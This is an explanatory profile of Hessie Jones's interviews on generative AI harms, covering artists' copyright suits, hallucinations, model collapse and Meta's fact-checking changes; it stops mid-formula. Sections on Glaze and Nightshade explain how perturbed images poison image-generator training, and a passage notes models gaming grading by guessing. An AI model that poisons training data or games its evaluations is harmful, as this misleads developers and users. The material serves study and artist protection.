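# Hessie Jones on the harms of generative AI: misinformation, deepfakes, copyright and training data

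## Who Hessie Jones is and how she writes about AI

Hessie Jones is a Canadian privacy strategist and Forbes contributor who hosts *Tech Uncensored*, a podcast on technology and start-ups. Since OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, part of her work has dealt with generative AI, software that produces text, images, sound or video after learning patterns from large collections of existing material. She is concerned with how this software affects artists, personal data and public information. She came to the subject through marketing and mostly covers it by interviewing people who build or study AI.

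### From data targeting to data rights

According to CogWorld, a think tank of which Jones is a member, she worked in advertising, banking and technology start-ups for more than 20 years, and her specialities included database marketing, loyalty programmes and data targeting. Data targeting means building profiles from what people do online and using them to decide which advertisement or offer each person sees. Jones worked with or for Citi, Scotiabank, Adidas and Yahoo!, where her work covered Mail, News, Finance and the question-and-answer site Yahoo! Answers. Mail and Answers consist almost entirely of what ordinary users type, so she would have seen first-hand how a company builds a business on what its users write.

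She also founded ArCompany on the idea that companies would have to learn to use social media data and then adapt to what they found. As data breaches and misuse became more common, she turned to privacy, identity and data ownership. She is a co-founding member of PIISA and of MyData Canada, which is part of an international movement that wants people to decide how others use data about them. She has also sat on a Women in AI Ethics council.

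Jones starts from the belief that business has to turn away from data surveillance and toward what CogWorld's profile of her calls "increased individual user data control". Anyone who holds that view will want to know whose data went into an AI system and whether those people agreed. The profile is undated, but it focuses on breaches, surveillance and social media and doesn't mention chatbots or image generators, so it may predate ChatGPT.

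### What the systems do with other people's material

Older AI systems mostly did one job each, such as predicting sepsis in intensive care or telling dogs from cats in pictures. David Danks, a professor of data science, philosophy and policy at the University of California, San Diego, gave these examples in Altitude Accelerator's *AI Security in the World of Generative AI*, a 2024 episode of Jones's podcast. A generative system takes a request in ordinary language, called a prompt, and the same system can handle recipes, chess advice and biochemistry.

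That range depends on very broad training data, the text, images and other material from which a model learns. Developers get much of it by scraping, which means automatically copying material from websites, usually without asking the people who made it or appear in it. Danks told Jones that only a few companies can afford to build the largest models, and that they all scrape as much of the web as they can, so their models learn from much the same data and become similar. He worried about an "algorithmic monoculture" in which everybody relies on similar systems, so one flaw does damage everywhere at once.

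A large language model (LLM) is a generative system that produces text by predicting what comes next. To train one, software cuts scraped text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could follow. The training software then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token that actually followed would get a higher probability next time. The usual measure of error is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to that token. If the model gave it 0.9, the error is about 0.1; if it gave it 0.01, the error is about 4.6, and the correction is larger. Over trillions of tokens, these small corrections leave the model with patterns of grammar, fact and style. The model doesn't store the text as a collection of documents, although it can sometimes reproduce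 passages word for word.

Zhuo Li, the founder of the AI-security company HydroX AI and the other guest on that episode, explained to Jones how a finished model answers a question, such as where to buy candy. The system splits the question into tokens, passes them as numbers through many layers of calculation and produces one token of an answer. It adds that token to the text and repeats the procedure for the next one, which is why answers appear on the screen bit by bit. The system chooses each token partly by chance, so the wording often differs when someone asks the same question twice. Li said this is because developers strike a balance between creativity and predictability.

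This basic procedure doesn't check whether a sentence is true, though many products now add web searches and other checks. Models can therefore hallucinate, meaning they present false statements as fact. Danks mentioned books and news stories that do not exist, and court cases that an AI system invented for a legal brief. He doesn't much like the word "hallucination" because he sees these as plain errors of the sort that AI systems have always made.

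Image generators learn from pictures with captions. In the common design, called diffusion, developers add random noise to the training pictures and train the model to remove it. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, guided by the user's description. A well-known source of captioned pictures is LAION, a volunteer project. The Japan Times (2023) visited Christoph Schuhmann, a high school teacher on the outskirts of Hamburg whose small team was building LAION into the world's biggest free set of AI training data. The developers of the image generators Stable Diffusion and Imagen had already used it. LAION's data pairs links to images on the web with the text that appeared with them, and a painter or private person whose picture is linked may never know. Schuhmann has also been a guest on *Tech Uncensored*.

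### Her pieces on generative AI

Altitude Accelerator, the start-up organisation behind *Tech Uncensored*, credits Jones as host of 48 episodes. Its episode list includes many on subjects unrelated to the harms of AI, such as tariffs, pitching to investors and new materials for fashion. Jones also writes articles, including one on start-up investment, published under her name on the Altitude Accelerator site, and one on LLM data security. The newsroom of Enkrypt AI (2024), a security vendor, lists the second article's title without a byline and dates it 31 May 2024.

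Jones's own words below come mostly from three podcast transcripts: the security episode, Altitude Accelerator's *Generative AI is a Crisis for Copyright Law* and its *Balancing Innovation, Human Judgment, and Connection in the Workplace*. The dates in the table for the podcasts and the investment article are estimates based on events mentioned in them.

| Date | Piece | Where it appears | Subject |
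|---|---|---|---|
| 31 May 2024 | *Will LLM Adoption Demand More Stringent Data Security Measures?* (article) | Listed by Enkrypt AI | Data security and language models |
| Autumn 2024 | *AI Security in the World of Generative AI* (podcast) | Altitude Accelerator | New security and privacy risks, with Danks and Li |
| Early 2025 | *Meta Ends Third-Party Fact-Checking* (podcast) | Altitude Accelerator | Facebook's owner and public information |
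| 2025 | *Generative AI is a Crisis for Copyright Law* (podcast) | Altitude Accelerator | Artists and copyright, with the computer scientist Ben Zhao |
| 2025 | *Automating Legal Profession* (podcast) | Altitude Accelerator | Automation in legal work |
| 2025 | *Politics, Central Control, Privacy Challenges and the Threat to the Information Ecosystem* (podcast) | Altitude Accelerator | Political power, privacy and information |
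| Mid-2025 | *Balancing Innovation, Human Judgment, and Connection in the Workplace* (podcast) | Altitude Accelerator | Trust, thinking and dependence on chatbots, with Jing Hu |
| About late 2025 | *Have General Purpose Models Changed the Rules for Startup Investment?* (article) | Altitude Accelerator | Language models and investing |

The investment article suggests that Jones is not opposed to the technology. She opens it by announcing that "vibe coding is here", meaning that people can now build software by describing what they want to an AI system. She adds that anyone with a good idea can build a working prototype this way.

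### Figures first, then a specialist

Jones often opens an episode with a short speech full of statistics and recent news. In the security episode, she cited the consultancy McKinsey for the claim that 72 percent of enterprises had adopted generative AI. She then cited a forecast by the research firm Gartner that, by the end of 2025, companies would abandon 30 percent of their generative AI projects after a first trial. She also said, without naming a source, that language models were 22 percent accurate when insurers used them on their own business data.

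These openings are the weakest evidence in her work. McKinsey's 72 percent was for AI of every kind, and its figure for regular use of generative AI was 65 percent. The accuracy figure, whatever its origin, describes models from 2024 or earlier and can't be assumed to hold for those of late 2026. In the 2025 workplace episode she relied on Hostinger, a web-hosting company, for an adoption rate of 78 percent and for the claim that 280 million of the world's 359 million companies use AI. But 280 million is 78 percent of 359 million, so it looks as if somebody multiplied a survey result by the number of companies in the world instead of counting the ones that use AI.

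Jones turns to her guest after the figures. She prepares these conversations in advance. Hu, a former biochemist and product manager who now writes about AI, remarked on air that Jones had sent questions ahead, and Jones had also sent articles from Rolling Stone and the Guardian. So Jones picks the topics and some of the reading, and the guest supplies most of the technical claims. She is willing to ask elementary questions. She asked Danks to define generative AI for listeners, and Zhao to explain how a computer "sees" a picture.

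A claim in one of her interviews may therefore not be her own. Jones, for example, called the idea that developers are running out of training data "fantastically false" because people will keep making data, though she allowed that there was an argument for it. Li called the idea "partially correct", saying that the public material anyone can easily collect from the web is running out, while hospitals, banks and other businesses hold a great deal that scrapers can't reach. Danks agreed with Li. The two views are compatible if Jones was thinking of all data and Li only of public data, but they suggest different worries. If Li is right, private records become more valuable to developers as public data runs out, which ought to trouble a privacy advocate more than a general shortage would.

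Guests sometimes qualify her claims. Jones described a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology as being about cognitive decline. The researchers had measured the brain activity of people writing essays with and without ChatGPT. Hu preferred the term "cognitive offload", because the research covered only about four months and could not show lasting damage, but added that Jones's suspicion might turn out to be right.

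The transcripts are rough, and even the speakers' names need checking. In the security episode, Jones appears to introduce herself as "Hassan Jones". In the copyright interview, the start of a comparison between chatbots and the volleyball that Tom Hanks talks to in *Cast Away* appears under Jones's name. The comparison is evidently Zhao's, because he had raised the film and was trying to remember its title, which Jones then supplied.

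Her written articles call for a different kind of care, because ChatGPT drafted some of them. Jones told Hu that when ChatGPT came out she could "bang out like five articles within a week". She pasted in an interview transcript, asked for an outline and then had ChatGPT write the article from it. The drafts included conclusions she hadn't asked for, when she wanted only the facts, and she spent a long time re-editing and restructuring them to fit her style. She also found that simple words no longer came to her as easily. This experience gives her some first-hand standing when she asks what these tools do to people who rely on them. She didn't name the articles, and a sentence in one of them may have come from ChatGPT rather than from Jones or her guest.

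### Her work with start-ups

Jones works in the industry she questions. The host biography in Altitude Accelerator's *How Canadian Businesses Can Accelerate AI Adoption?* lists her as the organisation's Innovations Manager, supporting its incubator and its programme for companies preparing for investors. CogWorld describes her as a venture partner who invests in "Underestimated Founders", and her own podcast profile includes the line "Developing Data Privacy Solutions". She therefore has a professional interest in a healthy market for privacy products, whether or not she has a stake in any of them.

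Several of her guests sell such products. Andy Yen founded Proton, which offers encrypted mail, Jeff Shiner runs the password manager 1Password, and Patricia Thaine co-founded Private AI, whose software removes personal details from data. Both guests in the security episode had ties to the vendor HydroX AI, which Li runs and Danks advises. Jones told listeners about both ties at the start. Later she asked Li which services clients were buying, and Li listed testing a model before a company adopts it, monitoring it afterwards, and red teaming, in which friendly attackers try to make the model misbehave or reveal sensitive data.

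Li said that companies neither fully understand nor fully control the models they are adopting, and HydroX AI sells help with that problem. Li may well be right, since researchers with nothing to sell have long complained that these models are hard to interpret. But a vendor and its adviser shouldn't be the only sources on how urgent the problem is or how much a paid test would reduce it, and Jones didn't include a third. The copyright interview also features a remedy, software that Zhao and his research team at the University of Chicago developed for artists who want to protect their work from scrapers.

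## Artists' work, consent and copyright

The argument running through Jones's interview with Zhao is that developers trained image generators on artists' work without permission or payment, and people now use those generators to imitate the same artists. The law hasn't settled whether this is allowed, and artists need some protection in the meantime. Jones makes most of this argument in her opening speech, where, according to Altitude Accelerator's transcript, she speaks of "artistic exploitation" and of systems that copy styles more accurately than ever. Zhao adds the technical detail and criticizes the companies more harshly.

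### Scraping and imitation

People disagree about whether developers needed permission to use scraped images, but hardly anyone disputes that the scraping happened. In *Glaze*, a paper from Zhao's group, Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023) described LAION's largest dataset at the time as 5 billion images from 3 billion web pages. The dataset's collectors removed images with poor captions but not copyrighted ones.

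Users can imitate an artist's style in two ways. If the artist is famous, a user can ask for "a painting in the style of Greg Rutkowski", because the training data contains many of the Polish painter's pictures labelled with his name. For a lesser-known artist, the user downloads some of the work and fine-tunes an existing model on it, which means training the model further on a few new examples. According to Shan and colleagues, 20 pictures and 20 minutes on a cheap graphics card are enough. A Reddit user did this with the work of the American artist Hollie Mengert and then released the model for anyone to use. The person copying a style is therefore often a member of the public using a model that a company trained.

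The same paper includes a survey of 1,207 people, nearly all of them artists. Of these, 77 percent found imitations of 23 artists successful or very successful, 97 percent expected AI to reduce some artists' job security, and 24 percent believed it had already affected their own. Artists campaigning against AI imitation helped circulate the survey, so the respondents were probably more worried than artists in general, and the survey recorded their concerns about work rather than measuring lost income. But it supports Jones's emphasis on consent. Most participants were troubled by the scraping and not only by the existence of AI pictures, and one wrote that they would have "no problem" if developers asked artists and paid them.

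### How Glaze hides a style

Both of Zhao's tools exploit a difference between what people see in a picture and what software extracts from it. Zhao gave Jones the example of a panda photograph that an AI system labels a gibbon after changes that no person would notice. The example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, whose method changes nearly every pixel by a tiny amount. Zhao mistakenly dated it to 2013 and said that it involved a small number of pixels.

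To software, a picture is a long list of numbers. Goodfellow and colleagues calculated, for each number, whether raising or lowering it would increase the model's error, and then moved every number one small step in that direction:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here *x* is the picture, *y* the correct label, θ the model's internal numbers and *J* its error. The step size ε is too small to see, and η is the resulting change to the picture. Each step has little effect alone, but a photograph contains many thousands of numbers and all the steps push the same way, so together they are enough to change the model's answer. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review, also gives a version that pushes the model toward a particular wrong answer. Glaze and Nightshade also aim at a chosen target, but to mislead a model during training.

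An image generator contains a feature extractor, which turns a picture into a shorter list of numbers describing its subject, colours, style and so on. Earlier protective tools disturbed all of these features at once and used up most of the permitted change on things like the position of objects. Glaze concentrates on style:

1. It compares the artist's work with a collection of other styles and picks one at random from those that are moderately far away.
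2. An image generator redraws the artist's picture in that style while keeping the subject. Nobody publishes this copy, which serves only as a guide.
3. Glaze makes 500 rounds of small adjustments to the original until its features resemble those of the redrawn copy. The two pictures show the same thing, so most of the adjustment goes into style.

The adjustments minimise this quantity:

‖Φ(x + δ) − Φ(Ω(x, T))‖² + α · max(LPIPS(δ) − p, 0)

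The original picture is *x*, the added change is δ, and Ω(*x*, *T*) is the copy in target style *T*. Φ is the feature extractor, so the first part measures how far the altered picture's features still are from those of the copy. LPIPS estimates how visible the change is to a person. The second part adds a penalty, weighted by α, when that estimate exceeds the budget *p*, which was 0.05 in most of the tests.

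A model fine-tuned on the altered pictures learns to connect the artist's name with the wrong style. In Zhao's example, someone who tries to imitate an artist known for dark charcoal portraits gets something closer to a Jackson Pollock.

Shan and colleagues asked artists to compare imitations with the real work and judge whether the protection had succeeded. With Glaze, 93.3 percent said it had, compared with 4.6 percent for unprotected pictures. The figure was still 87.2 percent when the artist had treated only a quarter of the pictures the imitator used. Glaze was counted as successful if the imitation was ugly or in the wrong style, which seems fair, since neither would be much use to a copyist. Glaze does little for established artists whose older work is already in other people's hands, and Shan and colleagues warned that future methods might defeat it.

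### How Nightshade makes a dog train as a cat

Glaze protects one artist against someone who fine-tunes a model, while Nightshade targets the companies that train the original models. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) based *Nightshade* on the observation that even an enormous dataset contains relatively few pictures of any one thing. In a LAION collection of 600 million images, only about 0.1 percent had captions mentioning dogs. To change what a model learns about dogs, artists only have to outweigh the dog pictures.

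A crude way to poison training data is to publish cat pictures captioned "dog". This worked in tests with 500 to 1,000 pictures, but a developer can easily filter out pictures whose captions don't match. Nightshade starts with real, accurately captioned photographs of dogs and alters each one until its features resemble those of a typical cat picture made by an image generator. It minimises the same kind of quantity as Glaze, with the cat picture in place of the redrawn artwork and a slightly higher limit on visible change, 0.07.

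A person looking at a picture altered by Nightshade still sees a dog, and the caption is still "dog", but the training software receives the features of a cat with that word. After training on enough of these pictures, the model draws cats when users ask for dogs. A small number can be enough because they all push the model toward the same typical cat, while ordinary dog photographs differ in many ways, so their effects on training partly cancel out.

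Shan and colleagues made models produce the wrong thing 70 to 80 percent of the time with 50 altered images, and more than 84 percent of the time with 200. These numbers depend on the size of the dataset. On average, Nightshade needed altered images equal to about 2 percent of the clean images related to the subject. One test model had learned from a million images, about 2,260 of them related to each subject, and 2 percent of that is 45. If the ratio held for a subject with 240,000 clean images, artists would need about 4,800 altered ones, far more than 50. Organised artists could manage that.

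A model with altered dog pictures in its training data also drew "puppy" and "husky" badly, and when the team attacked 250 subjects with 100 images each, the model got worse at everything. Research from 2025 onward has found that people who try to defeat such protections often succeed.

### Her question about beneficial AI

Jones asked Zhao how he would answer critics who say he might be harming "the development of beneficial AI". He replied that he would ask "what beneficial AI". Text generators make things up, he said, and image generators can produce pictures that belong to other people. When he asks for applications that earn money and help society, there is a long pause, and then people usually suggest replacing customer-service staff. He doubted that chatbots could do even this reliably, and mentioned an airline that had to honour a discount its chatbot had invented. (He named Delta,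 but the well-known case involved Air Canada.)

Jones didn't press him, and the reply doesn't really answer the objection. A tool that spoils training data spoils it for good products as well as bad ones, however many of each there are. The reply is also out of date, since useful applications are easy to name as of late 2026.

Zhao had given a better answer earlier in the interview, when he compared Nightshade to hot sauce on your own lunch, which bothers only someone who steals it. A developer who pays for a licence can get the unaltered pictures, and Zhao wants to make scraping expensive enough that companies choose to pay. This is a good answer to a company that ignores an artist's refusal. It works less well for volunteers and university researchers, who also use scraped collections but can't afford to license or clean millions of pictures, and who would probably suffer before Google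 or OpenAI did.

### The lawsuits on her list

Jones said generative AI companies had faced at least 30 major copyright lawsuits by late 2024. That is about right for American suits over text, music and pictures together. The transcript is punctuated as if all 30 were about images, which would be far too many, but the words "related to image copyright infringement" probably belong to her next sentence, about the photo agency Getty Images.

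Jones said Getty had accused Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, of misusing over 12 million photographs, which matches Getty's American complaint. She gave $1.7 billion as the amount at stake in Britain, which is the amount claimed, not awarded. She also mentioned a suit in Canada, apparently by mistake, as Getty sued in London and Delaware.

Getty has done poorly in Britain. During the trial it dropped its main claim about training, because it lacked evidence that the training had taken place there. In November 2025 the High Court rejected its remaining copyright claim, holding that Stable Diffusion is not an "infringing copy" because the model doesn't store Getty's photographs. Getty won only a narrow trademark point about generated pictures that carried its watermark. The court later gave Getty permission to appeal on the copyright question. By then Getty had moved its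 American case to California.

In August 2024, a federal judge in California let the central copyright claims go ahead in the visual artists' class action against Stability AI, Midjourney, DeviantArt and Runway. The painter Karla Ortiz, one of the plaintiffs, also helped Zhao's group with Glaze. In *Zhang v. Google*, the photographer Jingna Zhang and other artists sued Google over its image generator Imagen, and the court combined their case with one brought by writers. Neither case had gone to trial by the end of 2025.

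The fourth case, Thomson Reuters's suit against the legal-research start-up Ross Intelligence, has gone furthest in the courts. A trial court ruled for Thomson Reuters in February 2025. Jones called the decision a "landmark ruling" and predicted that it would affect the image cases, though no other court had to follow it. A federal appeals court upheld the decision on 29 September 2026. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* described this as the first American appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use.

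### Fair use

American law allows copying without permission if the use is fair. Courts consider the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, how much of it was copied, and the effect on its market. A use is more likely to be fair if it is "transformative", meaning it does something new with the material instead of replacing the original.

Jones took her episode's title from an earlier essay by Kate Crawford and Jason Schultz, *Generative AI Is a Crisis for Copyright Law*. Crawford and Schultz expected American courts to accept AI training as fair use, as courts had in 2015 accepted Google's scanning of books to build a searchable index. At the time, no court had treated training as infringement. They also saw a problem with generated pictures, since it is unclear whether the infringer is the person who collected the data, the company that trained the model or the user who typed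 the request.

Their prediction proved fairly accurate in June 2025, when two federal judges in California ruled on language models trained on books. Judge William Alsup held that Anthropic's training was fair use and highly transformative. Two days later, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta, but only because the authors had offered too little evidence of harm to their market. Chhabria thought that training without permission would often be illegal, because a model can flood the market with competing works. JSK Journalism Fellowships reported that law professors who supported the authors had similarly argued that Meta's training was not transformative, because its purpose was to enable works that compete with the ones it copied.

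An artist who loses commissions could make the same argument, and it's probably the best one available to the artists on Jones's list. But they would need evidence of lost sales or commissions, and a survey of artists' fears like the one in the Glaze paper won't be enough.

Alsup's ruling also led to the settlement that people often cite as proof that AI companies must pay for training data. He had found that Anthropic could train on books it bought but had no right to build a permanent library from pirated copies. The $1.5 billion settlement, which Fortune reported on 5 September 2025, came to about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, and Anthropic agreed to destroy the pirated files. It covered Anthropic's past conduct, left authors free to sue over what the company's models produce, set no precedent about training, and paid nothing for pictures. The settlement arose from the piracy,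 so an illustrator whose work a company scraped from a public website would have a harder time getting a similar payment.

The Ross ruling is better news for artists. Ross wanted to build a search engine that would answer legal questions with passages from court opinions, which nobody owns. A contractor wrote about 25,000 practice questions with sample answers to train it, and based many of the questions on Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of legal points written by Thomson Reuters's editors. The finished product never displayed the headnotes, but Judge Montgomery-Reeves found that the copying was not fair use. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2026), she called it "no more than an ordinary copyright case", since Ross had copied the material for a very similar purpose and meant to compete directly with Westlaw.

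So a developer can lose even if its product never reproduces the work it learned from. But Ross's system was not generative, as Montgomery-Reeves pointed out, and few image generators set out to replace one particular product. Jones was right that the case would matter, but the ruling binds only the federal courts in Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the US Virgin Islands, so the judges hearing the artists' cases in California can rule differently.

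Some authors dislike the ruling too. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticised the court's handling of merger, the rule that copyright doesn't cover wording when there are very few ways to express an idea. This criticism has some merit, because Westlaw's editors generally follow the language of the judicial opinions they summarise. But the ruling covers 2,243 headnotes for which the practice questions closely matched Westlaw's wording and clearly differed from that of the opinions.

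Copyright doesn't protect an artist's style, and none of these rulings changes that. In March 2025, when people were using ChatGPT to turn photographs into imitations of Studio Ghibli's films, a lawyer told Fortune (2025) that a generated picture could still raise copyright issues if specific elements matched a frame of a film. OpenAI did begin refusing requests for the style of a living artist, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Halts Studio Ghibli-Style Images Trend*, but it can withdraw that policy at any time. The questions are still open in Canada, where Jones lives, though *AI at the Easel or at the Photocopier?* argues that Canadian law already forbids both the training and the production of images that closely resemble unique elements of an artist's style.

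### Who would gain from stronger copyright

Carys Craig, a Canadian law professor, shares many of the worries about generative AI but thinks copyright is the wrong way to deal with them. In *The AI Copyright Trap* (2025), she argues against giving copyright owners control over the use of their work as training data. According to the abstract, which pixelsham's *AI and the Law* reproduces, such control would probably "do more harm than good", because good data would become too expensive for all but the most powerful companies. In *ARTificial* (2024), Micaela Mantegna reaches a similar conclusion about copyright.

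The Ross case is an awkward example for Jones. She presents it as a victory against an AI company, but three computer science students from the University of Toronto founded Ross, and the winner was a multinational publisher that trains its own AI on the same headnotes. Before the appeal was decided, Tori Noble, a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, pointed out on Techdirt that the lawsuit had already put Ross out of business. She thinks compulsory licensing would help the largest AI companies keep smaller ones out.

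Zhao told Jones that in the music-sharing cases of the early 2000s, the injured record companies had the money and the lawyers to win, whereas now the companies accused of copying have the money. This is true of Ortiz against Stability AI and Zhang against Google, but not of Thomson Reuters against the start-up Ross. A rule written for the artists' cases would also apply to start-ups.

Craig and Noble are probably right that licences would hurt small developers. But free data hasn't produced a competitive industry either, since the few companies Danks described to Jones reached their position while scraping whatever they could. The effect on competition also doesn't settle whether artists should have a say. If a small company can't afford to pay illustrators, it doesn't follow that they should work for it for nothing.

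A more serious difficulty for Jones is that licence fees might never reach the artists. Many illustrators sign their rights over to a publisher or studio, which could then sell a licence without consulting them. A speaker at a November 2025 conference held by Silicon Flatirons (2026) said that the lawsuits had exposed divisions between "creative laborers and industrial rightsholders". Crawford and Schultz point to the recent union agreements of American writers, actors and directors, many of whom don't own the copyright in their work but could still bargain over AI. Freelance illustrators would find this harder, since most work on commission and have no single employer to bargain with.

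## False information and deepfakes

Jones has touched on chatbots' unintended errors, people's use of the same software to deceive, and social media companies' decisions to stop checking what their users share. She asked Zhao about model errors in the copyright interview, and she devoted an episode in early 2025 to Meta's decision to end professional fact-checking in the United States. She has said much less about deliberate deception, mostly in brief remarks about phishing, impersonation and attacks on women.

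### Whether false answers can come back as facts

Jones asked Zhao whether people might take hallucinations for facts and feed them back into models, until nobody could tell them from the truth. In the transcript from Altitude Accelerator, Zhao answers that models can't tell true from false to begin with. A model repeats something confidently because it appeared in, say, 20,000 documents. His examples were Google's AI search summaries, which had told people to eat rocks and put glue on pizza, and he blamed jokes on Reddit. (The glue did come from Reddit, but the rocks came from the satirical newspaper The Onion.)

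This explains how a falsehood gets into an answer, but Jones had asked about it coming round again. That happened in March 2023, in an episode described by News Literacy Matters, a site hosted by the City University of New York:

1. Somebody joked on the forum Hacker News that Google had already shut down its new chatbot, Bard.
2. A user asked Bard about its own closure. Bard drew on the joke and answered that it had closed.
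3. The answer circulated online.
4. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, when asked whether Google had shut Bard down, said yes and cited Bard's answer.

Anyone who compared the two chatbots would have found that they agreed, but both answers traced back to the same joke. This could happen without retraining either model because the chatbots were searching the web.

The slower version of the loop happens when models are trained on other models' output. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new model on the previous one's output. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails.

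Part of the cause is sampling. Suppose one document in a thousand mentions some fact, and each new model learns only from a thousand documents written by the previous one. The chance that none of them mentions the fact is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. Once the fact is lost, no later model can recover it, so rare facts tend to disappear first.

But developers don't normally throw away their old data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) tested both replacing the data in each generation and adding new output to the existing data. In their simplest mathematical case, replacement makes the error grow steadily, while accumulation keeps it to at most about 1.64 times the first model's error (π²/6, the sum of 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …). Their tests on language models gave similar results.

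So the loop Jones described exists, but a general collapse is avoidable. Her worry about particular falsehoods is harder to dismiss, since someone could publish them in bulk for chatbots to find. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated claims from Pravda, a pro-Russian network, 33 percent of the time. Alyukov and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, tested four chatbots and found such claims in only 5 percent of answers. They thought the chatbots mostly cited Pravda on obscure subjects for which better sources were scarce. The two tests used different questions, so the gap reflects the questions as much as the chatbots.

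### Wrong answers about news and air fares

In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, one of the largest studies of such errors. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, including Canada, judged about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem, not necessarily a false claim, in 45 percent of the answers. Serious problems with sources, such as missing or misleading attributions, appeared in 31 percent, and major inaccuracies in 20 percent. The journalists tested the free versions in mid-2025, so the figures are probably too high for the best systems of late 2026.

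The airline discount that Zhao described to Jones as "tremendous" and "ridiculous" appears to be the one in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Air Canada's chatbot said that a passenger could buy a ticket and claim the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. The chatbot linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which didn't allow this. Air Canada in effect argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

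The discount was therefore ordinary. The chatbot may not have been a language model, since Moffatt used it in November 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out, and Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal what kind of software it was. The case still shows that a company can't deny responsibility for what its chatbot tells a customer.

Zhao also mentioned invented passages in medical transcripts, for which he had better evidence. In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke and colleagues tested OpenAI's transcription software on recorded interviews, some with people who had a language disorder. About 1 percent of the transcripts contained phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken, a worrying rate for medical records, and 38 percent of those inventions were harmful, for example because they added violence.

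### Zhao on reasoning and the plateau

Jones asked Zhao what OpenAI meant by a "reasoning" model, and said she assumed it was still a matter of probability. Zhao said the word was marketing. He said these models can't even understand that if A equals B, then B equals A. A chatbot could name Tom Cruise's mother but couldn't identify her son from her name.

The example comes from *The Reversal Curse* (2023), in which Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 about celebrities and their parents. Given the celebrity, it named the parent 79 percent of the time, but given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33 percent of the time. This tested what the model could recall from training, and Zhao mistook a real weakness in recall for an inability to do logic. When the prompt contained the fact, models could easily reverse it.

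Later results are evidence against the claim that AI models can't reason. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which require written proofs. By late 2026, AI had settled research problems that had been open for decades, with proofs that a computer can check line by line. Jones is still right that the models choose each token by probability, but it doesn't follow that they can't reason.

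The part of his plateau claim that concerned accuracy has held up better. He told Jones that getting software 80 percent right is fairly easy, but that the last errors turn up in rare and unexpected situations. A machine can check a proof but usually can't check a sentence about yesterday's news. He thought the practical remedy was to have the model translate a question into a database query and then put the result into ordinary language. Many chatbots now look things up in roughly this way. The broadcasters' results suggest that this helps less than he hoped, because an assistant can find a good source and still misreport it.

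Zhao also believed that hallucination comes from the architecture of the models. Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, attribute much of it to how developers grade models. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", a model can raise its score by guessing. They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than, say, 75 percent confident, and taking off three points for a mistake. A guess with a 60 percent chance of being right would then score an average of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, which is worse than the zero points for "I don't know". This could make models invent less, though it wouldn't give them a way to check whether an answer is true.

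### Meta's fact-checkers

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, had paid outside organisations since 2016 to check posts that might be false. On 7 January 2025, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the American programme would end. Sanders and Catalanello report in *Meta ending third-party fact-checking partnership with US partners, including PolitiFact* (2025) that he cited the political environment after Donald Trump's election victory and a wish to return to "free expression". According to Jones's summary, he argued that the fact-checkers were politically biased and had undermined trust. Meta also said its moderation made too many mistakes, perhaps in one or two of every ten removals.

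The fact-checkers replied that they had never censored anyone, since Meta decided what happened to a post. Poynter (2025), the institute that owns PolitiFact, added that the change affected ten American partners but not similar arrangements in about 119 countries. *The Art of the (Platform) Deal*, a scholarly article, interprets the decision as a way to win favour with right-wing politicians and avoid regulation. The timing makes this plausible but can't show what Zuckerberg believed.

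In Altitude Accelerator's *Meta Ends Third-Party Fact-Checking*, Jones called moderation "a moral decision" that should reflect the values of most people and help them make informed choices. She later asked whether individuals should have to decide what is true when "technology could do that for us".

Neither guest quite agreed. Eryk Salvaggio, an artist and researcher, shared her dislike of Meta's decision but thought individuals must judge for themselves. He objected to the algorithm that selects what they see because it rewards hostility, and people often share claims to show whose side they are on, not because they believe them. Maria Amelie, whose Norwegian company sells fact-checking software, said most users disliked being told "true" or "false" even when the software was right. They wanted help understanding a subject. She also said Meta could have prevented much of the spread of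 false information by removing the share button, but that this would have been bad for business.

I would be a mistake to count Amelie's finding as support for Meta, because its replacement also attaches corrections to posts.

 

Under that replacement, called community notes, users write corrections and other users rate them. QUT, an Australian university, published a critical account noting that the European Union was investigating whether the similar system on X works. Jones pointed out that only a small share of the notes ever appear, and the design explains why. Meta said it would start from X's published algorithm, which predicts each rating like this:

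rating = μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ · *f*ₙ

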